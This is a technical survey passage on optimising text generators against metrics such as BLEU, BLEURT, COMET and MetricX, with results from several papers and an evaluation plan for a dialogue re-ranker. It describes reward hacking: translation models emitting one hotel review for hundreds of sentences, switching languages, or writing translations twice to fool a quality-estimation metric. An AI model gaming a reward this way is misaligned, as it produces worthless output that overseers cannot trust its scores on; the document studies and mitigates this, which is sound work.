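| Candidate | Probability | Metric score | Probability × (score − average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

The last column shows whether training raises or lowers each candidate's probability, and how strongly. Training makes B more probable and C less probable. The metric can be any program that returns a number, because training changes only the probabilities.

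Reinforcement learning states the same goal as a reward to maximise:

J(θ) = average of R(x, h), with h sampled from the generator

If R is −Δ, the two goals are identical. The basic method, REINFORCE, samples an output and changes its log-probability in proportion to R − b, where b is a baseline such as the average reward. Most recent experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same input and standardises their rewards:

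advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Standardising the scores can make a trivial difference count as much as a large one, so GRPO depends on the metric ranking even near-equal outputs correctly. The full method limits the size of each update and usually subtracts a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from the original model.

### Early results with BLEU, ROUGE and caption metrics

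In ordinary training, the generator learns to predict each word of a reference text from the correct words before it. When generating text, it must continue from its own words, and developers grade the result with a different measure, such as BLEU. Gehrmann describes how researchers in the 2010s tried to close this gap by using the metric as the reward, first for translation and captions and then for summaries.

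The early results were mixed. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's 2016 translation system, but human ratings did not improve. Romain Paulus and colleagues found that training a summariser only on ROUGE gave high ROUGE scores but less readable summaries, and that adding the ordinary training loss helped. For image captions, SPIDEr combines SPICE, which measures how well a caption captures the objects and their relations, with CIDEr, which measures the wording. People preferred captions from models trained on SPIDEr to those from ordinary training.

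In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. As they selected summaries more strongly for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected for the reward model's score.

According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meaning instead of words greatly reduced this kind of reward hacking. However, some of them can fail in a more extreme way.

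### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to look for weaknesses in metrics. They first trained small models in the ordinary way to translate English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, using 12 beam search candidates per sentence.

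The table shows how the scores changed for English–German by the time the training metric reached its peak. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. UniTE, like COMET, was trained on human ratings.

| Training metric | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
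| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% |

Training the text generator on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the obliging staff. It produced the same review with one letter capitalised differently another 386 times.

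The review isn't correct German, since it contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". Yet BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference.

BARTScore had universal translations too. The German–English model trained on it repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. The two most common versions, which differed only in the number of repeats, appeared 141 and 137 times.

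Training on BERTScore caused no such collapse. In all six directions, BERTScore rose by less than 1% and BLEU changed by less than 2%. This stability counts in BERTScore's favour, but it also means that training on it gained little. BLEU barely moved either, probably because the team had already used it to choose the starting models.

BLEURT's weakness depended on the target language. Training on it also cut BLEU by 97% for translation into Chinese and by half for translation into Finnish. For translation into English, BLEU fell by only 1% to 7% and COMET rose. A developer who tested only translation into English would have missed the problem.

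### Why the models collapsed, and two remedies

Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the English–German training data. They suggest that the translation model produced such sentences easily because it had seen so many, and that BLEURT overrated them because its own training data came partly from similar sources. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining either model without the reviews.

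The researchers attribute BARTScore's universal translations to its reliance on a language model's probabilities, because repeated simple words are easy to predict. When they trained on BARTScore's recall, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation, they found universal suffixes instead. Adding one of these to a correct translation did not lower its score.

Their first remedy adds back the ordinary training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reference's words:

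loss = λ × minimum risk loss + (1 − λ) × ordinary loss

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT no longer caused a collapse. BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable, and the metrics trained on human ratings improved. Stopping the original training before the collapse gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

The second remedy is to train on two metrics together. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore kept the word-based scores roughly level and raised the COMET and UniTE scores. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Both combinations prevented the collapse, since a bad sentence would have had to score well on both metrics at once.

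The team confirmed this by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model produces the same output many times. It was 6.58 for the model trained on BLEURT alone, the same as if the model had produced about 96 different outputs equally often. For both combinations it was 11.55, the highest value possible with 3,003 sentences, so almost every output was different.

Repetition is only one possible fault in a translation, though, and nobody rated the repaired translations. The evidence that they were better comes from COMET and UniTE, which use the same pre-trained model and may have the same weaknesses. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a weakness that all the metrics share.

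### Rewards that need no reference

A quality estimation (QE) reward lets developers train on text that nobody has translated, which is attractive for languages with few translations. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tried this in *Mending the Holes* (2026), using GRPO with MetricX as the reward to train LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter translation model that covers about 100 languages.

With the QE reward alone, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX scores the output against the source without checking whether it is in the requested language. In one example, a Korean translation of an English sentence scored well although the target language was Chinese. In preliminary tests, a much smaller model exploited the metric differently, by writing every translation twice. MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched.

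Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. A program first identifies the output's language and gives the worst possible reward, −25, if it is wrong. Otherwise

reward = QE score + 20 × word alignment score

The alignment score measures how well words in the source match words in the translation. It is the F1 of the share of source words with a match and the share of translation words with a match, so it penalises both omissions and additions.

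The table shows the effect of each step. The last two columns cover translation into seven major languages. BLEU here counts pieces of words, and XCOMET-XL includes a penalty for using the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| QE | 92.4% | 40 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| QE and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
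| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 20.9 | 72.4 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

When word alignment was left out of the reward, the model added material that was not in the source. BLEU fell below its starting value, but XCOMET-XL was slightly higher than with the full reward. Someone who evaluated only with XCOMET-XL would have chosen the model that added material.

People compared the final model with the original LLaMAX on two language pairs. They preferred the final model's translation 42% of the time for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada, and judged another 34% and 39% to be equally good. The repaired reward therefore improved real translations, but the repairs only cover faults the team noticed. The results were also sensitive to the reward's weights, since raising the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 cut validation BLEU from 19.7 to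 16.7.

### A reward model that goes out of date

A reward can also fail because the generator changes during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time. When they used it to train Qwen, the reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those from ordinary training on GPT-4o's output. Qwen had learned to add content that was not in the subtitles.

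The weak translations used to train the reward model had all come from the original Qwen, so the reward model could not correctly score the new kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model on Qwen's latest translations before each new round of training Qwen.

The reward model also has a second output that predicts BLEU without the reference, much as BERT-R does. This test used news translation, and the table shows the English–Chinese results. CometKiwi is a QE metric that was not used in training.

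| System | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 71.4 |
| Preference reward, first round | 33.3 | 69.6 |
| Preference reward, third round | 30.1 | 71.9 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, first round | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, third round | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Predicted BLEU helped here as one of two rewards. BLEU rose, as expected, and CometKiwi also rose slightly. The final model was only a little better than the one from ordinary training, and both were worse than the original Qwen at translating English into German, which neither had been trained on.

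Li and colleagues report that training the reward model on absolute error instead of squared error cut its error in predicting BLEU by 80%. They explain that squaring makes errors below 1 even smaller, which leaves the model little to learn from. This finding is relevant to BERT-R, which was trained to minimise squared error.

### BLEURT against other learned rewards

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their reward model, GRRM, reads all the candidate translations of a sentence together, writes a comparison, then ranks and scores them. They argue that this suits GRPO because a model that scores translations separately often gives several the same top mark, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

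The comparison also included two reward models that score each translation separately. One was trained on pairwise preferences, and the other writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The table shows BLEURT scores and grades given by a language model, gpt-oss-120b. The difficult texts are full of idioms, slang and technical terms.

| Reward | BLEURT, English into seven European languages | Judge | BLEURT, difficult English–Chinese texts | Judge |
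|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 57.1 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 66.6 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 81.9 |
| CometKiwi | 61.4 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 79.4 |
| Pairwise reward model | 56.5 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 66.9 |
| Reasoning, one at a time | 27.5 | 8.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 64.7 | 83.9 | 67.1 | 84.4 |

Training on BLEURT gave the highest BLEURT scores, but the judge rated the model trained with GRRM higher. The gap is modest, and GRRM learned from rankings by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may share some of the judge's biases. The differences are larger in the rows for the two separate scorers, where the translation model often answered in English regardless of the target language. Learning from preferences or reasoning about quality does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

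BLEURT did much better here than in the 2023 experiments, although both teams used the same version, BLEURT-20. Training on it raised the judge's grade for ordinary English–Chinese texts from 76.8 to 85.5.

### Metrics compared with reward models

Results like these support Gehrmann's argument that researchers working on metrics and those working on reward models should learn from each other. He found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in either field came from the other. The InstructGPT paper, for instance, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

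He also tested whether general language models had made specialised metrics unnecessary. He gave the models 7,793 summaries of news articles in several languages and had them judge whether each article supported its summary. The best general model's judgements had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric, which had the advantage of being trained on data from the same collection.

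Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge, because of Goodhart's law. He also warns that relying on a few shared benchmarks would encourage developers to optimise for those alone.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often BLEU and reward models agreed with users' preferences between general chatbot responses. It used about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena in which users had preferred one, with references written by other language models. BLEU with five references agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer response. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the paper gives 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another.

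BLEU needed good references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it agreed with users more than 72% of the time, but only 60.9% of the time with one from a very small Qwen model. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started from models with little or no training in following instructions and trained them on the 5,000 prompts for which the models' first attempts had the lowest BLEU. Most of these prompts were writing tasks. People wrote a little under half of the references in the collection, and language models wrote the rest.

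The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of general instructions, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary training on the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
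| Developer's own chatbot version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models almost as much as training with the reward model. The comparison with a random reward shows that the gains did not come from GRPO alone. On two of three datasets of questions that required factual answers, the larger Qwen model made better-supported claims when trained on BLEU than when trained with the reward model. On the third, the two versions did about equally well.

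But ordinary training on the same references worked at least about as well when it ran for as many steps, so much of the benefit may come from having good references, however the model learns from them. The two methods did produce different writing styles, with a shorter run of ordinary training leaving the Qwen models more long-winded and repetitive.

In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written each one. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's response in the remaining 47.5%. These results are fair evidence that training on BLEU did not produce nonsense, but they only weakly support the conclusion that the two models were equally good.

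Other rewards gave similar results in a smaller test with 1,000 prompts. BERTScore with five references reached 44.2, compared with 45.3 for BLEU with the original references. Averaging BLEU with the reward model had improved agreement with users, but training on the average gave only 43.9.

### Why BLEU worked here

Chang and colleagues attribute their success with BLEU, where earlier work had failed, to stronger language models, better references and better training methods. The two experiments with BLEURT-20 fit the first explanation, because the small translation model collapsed and the 7-billion-parameter model improved. But the experiments also differed in training method, data and number of steps, so model strength may not be the whole reason for the different results.

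The kind of mistake a metric makes probably also matters. BLEURT gave a high score to a hotel review whatever the reference was. BLEU would score that review near zero against almost any reference, because a high score requires the two texts to share several four-word sequences. BLEU's more common error is giving a good answer a low score, which makes training less efficient but doesn't train the generator to produce one meaningless sentence. For a strong language model, answering the question well may also be an easier way to match long phrases in the reference than assembling fragments.

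The starting models also had a lot of room for improvement. They sometimes did not follow the instruction at all, and even after training they scored well below the developers' own chatbot versions. BLEU was accurate enough to train them to answer in roughly the right form, with roughly the right facts. BERT-R's task was harder because it had to pick the best of five replies from a generator that could already do its task.

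The results also depended on the training prompts and references. In the test with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 when it trained on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, but fell below its starting score, to 33.4, when it trained on the easiest ones. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 34.6. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so it often could not match their length.

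BLEUBERI also used true BLEU scores, since every training prompt had a reference, whereas a re-ranker has to predict them. RIVAL's reward model is closer to a re-ranker because it predicts BLEU, but RIVAL combined this prediction with a second reward and retrained the model on the generator's latest outputs. BERT-R was not retrained in this way, although its generator did not change either.

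## How to evaluate a system tuned on metrics and limit the damage

A metric used to train a system or select its outputs is a poor measure of their quality. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro et al., 2025) calls this problem metric interference, and includes cases where the evaluation metric is only closely related to the one used for training or selection. Interference is direct when the metric is used to select outputs at run time, as in re-ranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the generator's parameters, for example as a training reward or a filter on the training data.

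### What interference does to the scores

To study indirect interference, the team trained a small language model to translate, using 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three quality estimation (QE) metrics. On English–Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the pairs it had selected. But all three filters raised BLEU too, from 21.7 to between 23.1 and 26.2, so filtering probably helped, and interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best.

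Direct interference had a stronger effect. The translation model Tower produced 20 candidates for each English sentence, and MBR decoding picked one. The table shows the English–Chinese scores; lower MetricX scores are better.

| Method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
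| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Choosing outputs by COMET score raised COMET by more than a point and lowered chrF by 3.5. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of that size would predict that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this prediction is too optimistic here.

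They also compared the scores one translation at a time. As a control, they used a larger version of Tower, which translates better without the use of any metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of its translations. When COMET was used to choose the translations, that share fell to about 63%, and for about a third of the translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF had not changed, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average.

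A translation can have a lower chrF without being worse, so the team repeated the analysis with human ratings from WMT 2024. COMET scores were again too high for the system that had used COMET.

### Why a second neural metric is not enough

Choosing translations with COMET and evaluating them with a different neural metric may not avoid interference. In the table, XCOMET and MetricX also showed an improvement. Most neural metrics for translation are trained on similar human ratings and use similar models, so they tend to overrate the same translations. BLEURT fell slightly on English–Chinese but rose with COMET on the other three language pairs tested.

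An ordinary correlation between two metrics does not reliably show whether they share errors. Among translations of the same sentence, COMET correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), but choosing translations by their COMET scores lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi.

Language models that grade translations have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, one such model, chose the Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

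### Correcting the tuned metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. For a system tuned on COMET, it works as follows.

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score each one with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
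3. Score the tuned system's translations with the same four metrics, and replace each COMET score with the forest's prediction.

Suppose untuned translations with a chrF of 40 and a MetricX of 1.4 usually have a COMET of 87. If a tuned translation has the same chrF and MetricX but a COMET of 89, the forest will predict about 87 and remove the extra 2 points.

The team tested this on WMT's 2024 human ratings, using the version of Tower that used COMET to choose its translations. The measure compares how confident we can be that one system beats another when judging by a metric and when judging by the human ratings, and 1 is perfect agreement. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

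| Score used to rank systems | Tower against all systems | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all systems, the correction did not change the average. Against the strong systems it helped by 0.007, a small gain for a method meant to repair the metric. Results also varied by language, with agreement rising from 0.548 to 0.602 for English–Japanese but falling from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian. A version that learned only from reference-based metrics, using translations from all the other systems, reached 0.866. That was the best of 18 variants scored on the same ratings, so it may not do as well on new data.

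Interference also inflates the neural metrics that MINTADJUST uses as inputs, so any error they all share remains in its prediction. Using only word-based metrics avoids this, but it reduced agreement to 0.607. The prediction has little basis if tuning produces text unlike anything in the forest's training data. MINTADJUST also removes any real improvement that only COMET can detect.

### Metrics that need no reference

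Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that reference-free metrics have a bias of their own, even though they avoid the narrowness of a single reference. Since such a metric needs only the input, as a generator does, anyone can turn it into a generator by searching for the output it scores highest. No other system can then beat that output on the same metric.

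Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. Running beam search on that model produced the translations with the highest Prism-src scores in every language pair, but their BLEURT scores were only average. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover ("Kater", which also means "tomcat"). Beam search produced "he has only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation's −1.6.

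The metrics generally scored human writing poorly. On German–English, Prism-src scored only one system below the human reference. QuestEval, which scores summaries by generating questions and checking the answers, scored nearly every summariser above the human summaries. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because it was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references. The BERTScore between a system's translations and these references had an average correlation of 0.95 with the system's Prism-src score and 0.92 with its COMET-QE score. Evaluating with a reference-free metric is therefore much like comparing a system's translations with the text that the metric's own model scores highest, which penalises a better translation for differing from that text.

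The study used BLEURT and ROUGE in place of human judges. Other evidence is more favourable to some of these metrics. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much metrics overrate machine translations relative to human ones, taking expert ratings as the standard. For Chinese–English, the bias was 0.62 standard deviations for BLEU, 0.27 for COMET and 0.13 for COMET-QE. With only one reference per sentence, COMET-QE scores also matched the expert ratings more closely than those of any reference-based metric. The bias seems to depend on the metric's design, and a score based on a generator's probabilities is the riskiest kind.

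BERT-R is a reference-free metric, since it scores a reply using only the user's message. It always chooses the reply with the highest predicted score in each pool, so the high scores of its choices are not evidence of quality. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour, but advise against using them to measure progress.

### A held-out measure of a different kind

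*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is careful to use one QE metric, CometKiwi, only to choose translations. It evaluates them against references with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, XCOMET and the newer metric Remedy, and adds a human evaluation for English–Japanese. The word-based metrics, BLEU and chrF++, can reveal when a gain appears only on neural metrics, but they can also wrongly suggest a problem when the wording changes for the better.

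ROUGE or chrF would add little to the evaluation of a re-ranker trained on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, because they also count overlap with the reference. In the English–Chinese data, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 0.94. A better held-out measure for a booking assistant is whether the reply conveys everything in the dialogue act, with the right names, times and prices. This catches omissions and wrong values, which word-overlap metrics barely penalise. It misses awkward phrasing, and if the check is a simple word search, it would accept "no wifi" as a mention of wifi.

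Developers should test a held-out measure before they rely on it. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes two checks. A language model makes some outputs worse, and the metric passes the sensitivity check if it lowers their scores. The stability check uses edits that should not affect quality:

stability = 1 − average of |score before − score after|

For the hotel assistant, one could change "free parking" to "paid parking" for the first check and to "parking at no charge" for the second. These checks reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to test for.

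### Fitting the weights to human ratings

BERT-R's sum gives each metric a weight that nobody chose. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *METAMETRICS*, set the weights from human ratings instead. They rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation tries different weights, estimates how agreement with the human ratings depends on them, and uses that estimate to choose the next weights to try. A second version replaces the weighted sum with decision trees, which can capture more complicated relations.

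On news summaries, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.143 for BLEU, 0.153 for METEOR, 0.206 for BERTScore, 0.262 for the fitted sum and 0.303 for the trees. On translation, the trees reached an average correlation of 0.825, the same as the best existing metric. Weights fitted to one set of image captions also beat every individual metric on another set, so the method's gains extended beyond the ratings used to fit it.

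Fitted weights reduce the influence of a metric that counts for too much, and they reduce double counting, but they cannot correct an error that all the metrics share. When two metrics were almost copies of each other, the search often dropped one. Kasai and colleagues found the same pattern with sums of three metrics. On Chinese–English translation, combining COMET-QE, COMET and BLEURT raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.61. Dropping COMET-QE, the only one that needs no reference, lowered it to 0.57, while dropping either of the others made no difference.

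Unusual outputs can distort the fit. On news summaries, the fitted sum that Kasai and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.41 for COMET alone. They traced this largely to one system, a GPT-2 model with no training on those articles. A strongly tuned system could cause a similar problem, since its outputs may differ from those in the rated sample. Winata and colleagues did not test dialogue, and nobody in these experiments used the fitted score to choose outputs and then had people rate them. Averaging metrics by rank, with no fitting, did improve translations in the human evaluation of Gemini described earlier.

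### Removing noise from MBR's comparisons

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the damage during selection in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. MBR's scores form a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each stand-in reference. MBR selects the candidate whose row has the highest average, so a few erratic scores can decide which one it selects.

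Singular value decomposition rewrites a table as a sum of simpler ones. In each simple table, every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. The first simple table captures the strongest pattern in the scores, and later ones capture progressively less. The researchers standardise the scores, keep only the first k tables, add them up and average the rows of the result:

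new score(i, j) = σ₁u₁ᵢv₁ⱼ + … + σₖuₖᵢvₖⱼ

Here i is the candidate, j is the stand-in reference, u and v are the row and column numbers, and σ is the strength of each pattern.

They tested this on English–German with 256 candidates from a small translation model. The table shows the change from ordinary MBR in the average of the metrics not used to choose the output. Changes are in standard deviations across the decoding methods compared, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

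| Utility metric | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +0.210* | +0.124* | +0.063 |
| BERTScore | +0.086* | +0.039* | +0.060* |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060* | +0.014 |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |

The clearest gain came with BLEURT and k = 1, where BLEURT fell by 1.0 point and BLEU rose by 0.6. The method made results slightly worse when BLEU was the utility metric. In one case it replaced a sensible translation of a question about duties and customs with "Muss ich Zölle oder Zölle bezahlen?", which asks whether the speaker must pay "duties or duties".

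The method can remove accidental errors, where a metric overrates a candidate against a few of the references, but not consistent ones. Yan and colleagues found a hotel review that BLEURT overrated against almost any reference. That review would score high all along its row, and the decomposition keeps strong patterns like this. There was also no human evaluation, so the evidence of improvement comes from metrics that may share errors. BERT-R could not use the method as it stands, because it scores each reply separately and has no table of comparisons.

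### Counting different outputs

Diversity checks are cheap and catch the most extreme failures. A developer can count how often the commonest output appears, or how many wordings the system uses for one dialogue act, as Liu and colleagues did. Either count would have exposed the translation model that answered hundreds of sentences with one hotel review. (Mixing in the ordinary training loss prevented that collapse.)

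A system can give a different wrong answer to every question, and errors add variety. Less variety can also be harmless, since a booking assistant may have only one good way to confirm a table. Both counts are more useful when compared with the same counts for the untuned system and for human replies.

### Blind human comparison

Human raters can catch errors that all the metrics miss, but they need to see the whole conversation and the facts behind the reply. Otherwise they will miss a wrong price in a fluent answer. Kasai and colleagues examined translations and summaries that crowdworkers and experts had rated differently, and another judge mostly agreed with the experts. Some crowdworkers had given high marks to fluent but inaccurate text.

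Detecting small differences between systems takes many human ratings. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) measured statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference, using human judgements of news summaries. For systems 1 to 2 ROUGE-1 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 summaries and 50% with 500, below the usual target of 80%.

Significant results from small studies also overstate the real effect because, as Card and colleagues explain, only an unusually large observed difference can reach significance when power is low.

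### An evaluation plan for a dialogue re-ranker

An evaluation of a re-ranker like BERT-R needs several baselines. Comparing it with a random candidate from the same pool shows what selection adds, and averaging the metric scores of all the candidates gives the expected score of a random choice without sampling noise. Greedy decoding, which the original study left out, is an alternative that needs little compute. Comparisons with the candidate that has the highest average log-probability and with MBR using BERTScore show whether training a re-ranker was worthwhile. A second version of the re-ranker, with standardised scores and only one BERTScore value, tests the effect of the hidden weights. The oracle shows how much improvement is possible with the same pool.

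Hu and colleagues offer a competing re-ranker for the same kind of conversation, but their published BLEU scores are not comparable because they calculated the scores on text in which placeholders replace details such as names and prices. For a fair comparison, both re-rankers would have to choose from the same candidates, with the same text processing.

| Measure | Role in the evaluation |
|---|---|
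| BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore, ConveRT similarity | Confirm that the training worked |
| Share of replies that convey the whole dialogue act correctly | Held-out check on accuracy |
| Grades from a language model that reads the whole conversation | Held-out check on fit |
| Wordings per dialogue act, commonest reply, average length | Warning of collapse or padding |
| Blind human ratings | Main result |

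For the human ratings, each rater sees the conversation and two replies in random order, one from the re-ranker and one picked at random from the same pool. The rater scores both from 1 to 5. The number of messages needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, here 0.1 points, and V is the variance of the difference between the two ratings of a message. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a rater's scores for the two replies have a correlation of 0.5, then

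V = 2 × 1² × (1 − 0.5) = 1

n = 7.85 × 1 / 0.1² = 785 messages, or 1,570 ratings

| Assumed V | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 393 |
| 1.0 | 785 |
| 1.5 | 1,178 |

A better estimate of V would come from a pilot with about 100 messages. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of assumptions and provide a simulation method for designs that don't fit a simple formula.

The formula ignores one problem, which is that raters differ in how much they like each system. If these preferences have a standard deviation of g across R raters, the average difference has a variance of

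V/n + g²/R

Detecting a difference of 0.1 points requires this to be no more than (0.1 / 2.8)², or about 0.00127. With g = 0.1 and three raters, the second term alone is 0.0033, so no number of messages would be enough. With 50 raters, it is 0.0002, and about 930 messages are needed. Fifty people judging 19 messages each would provide 950 pairs, or 1,900 ratings per question. MultiWOZ's test set has 1,000 conversations, so each message can come from a different conversation. When both methods pick the same reply, the difference is zero and nobody has to rate that reply.

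With 100 messages and three raters, as in BERT-R's original evaluation, a paired study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 points or more. (This assumes that averaging three raters reduces V from 1 to 0.6, and it ignores differences in their preferences.)

If raters simply pick the better reply, detecting a 55% preference also takes about 785 choices, not counting ties. Ties will be common when the candidates are similar, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* advises allowing for them in the analysis. It also warns that treating points on a rating scale as equally spaced, as the formula here does, can reduce power further.

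Metric scores can slightly reduce the number of human ratings needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) studies prediction-powered evaluation, which combines human ratings of some outputs with metric scores. In the simplest form, the developer averages the metric difference over all messages, then corrects that average by the average gap between the human and metric differences on the rated messages. This correction removes the metric's bias, so even a metric the system was tuned on is safe to use. But a metric whose correlation with the human differences is 0.3 saves at most 0.3², or 9%, of the ratings.

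The developer should settle the main question and the decision rule before collecting any ratings. With 950 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 points either side of the observed difference. If the interval lies wholly above zero, the re-ranker beats a random pick, and comparing it with greedy decoding can then show whether it is worth running. If the interval lies wholly between −0.1 and 0.1, any effect is smaller than the difference the study was designed to detect, regardless of any change in BLEU.
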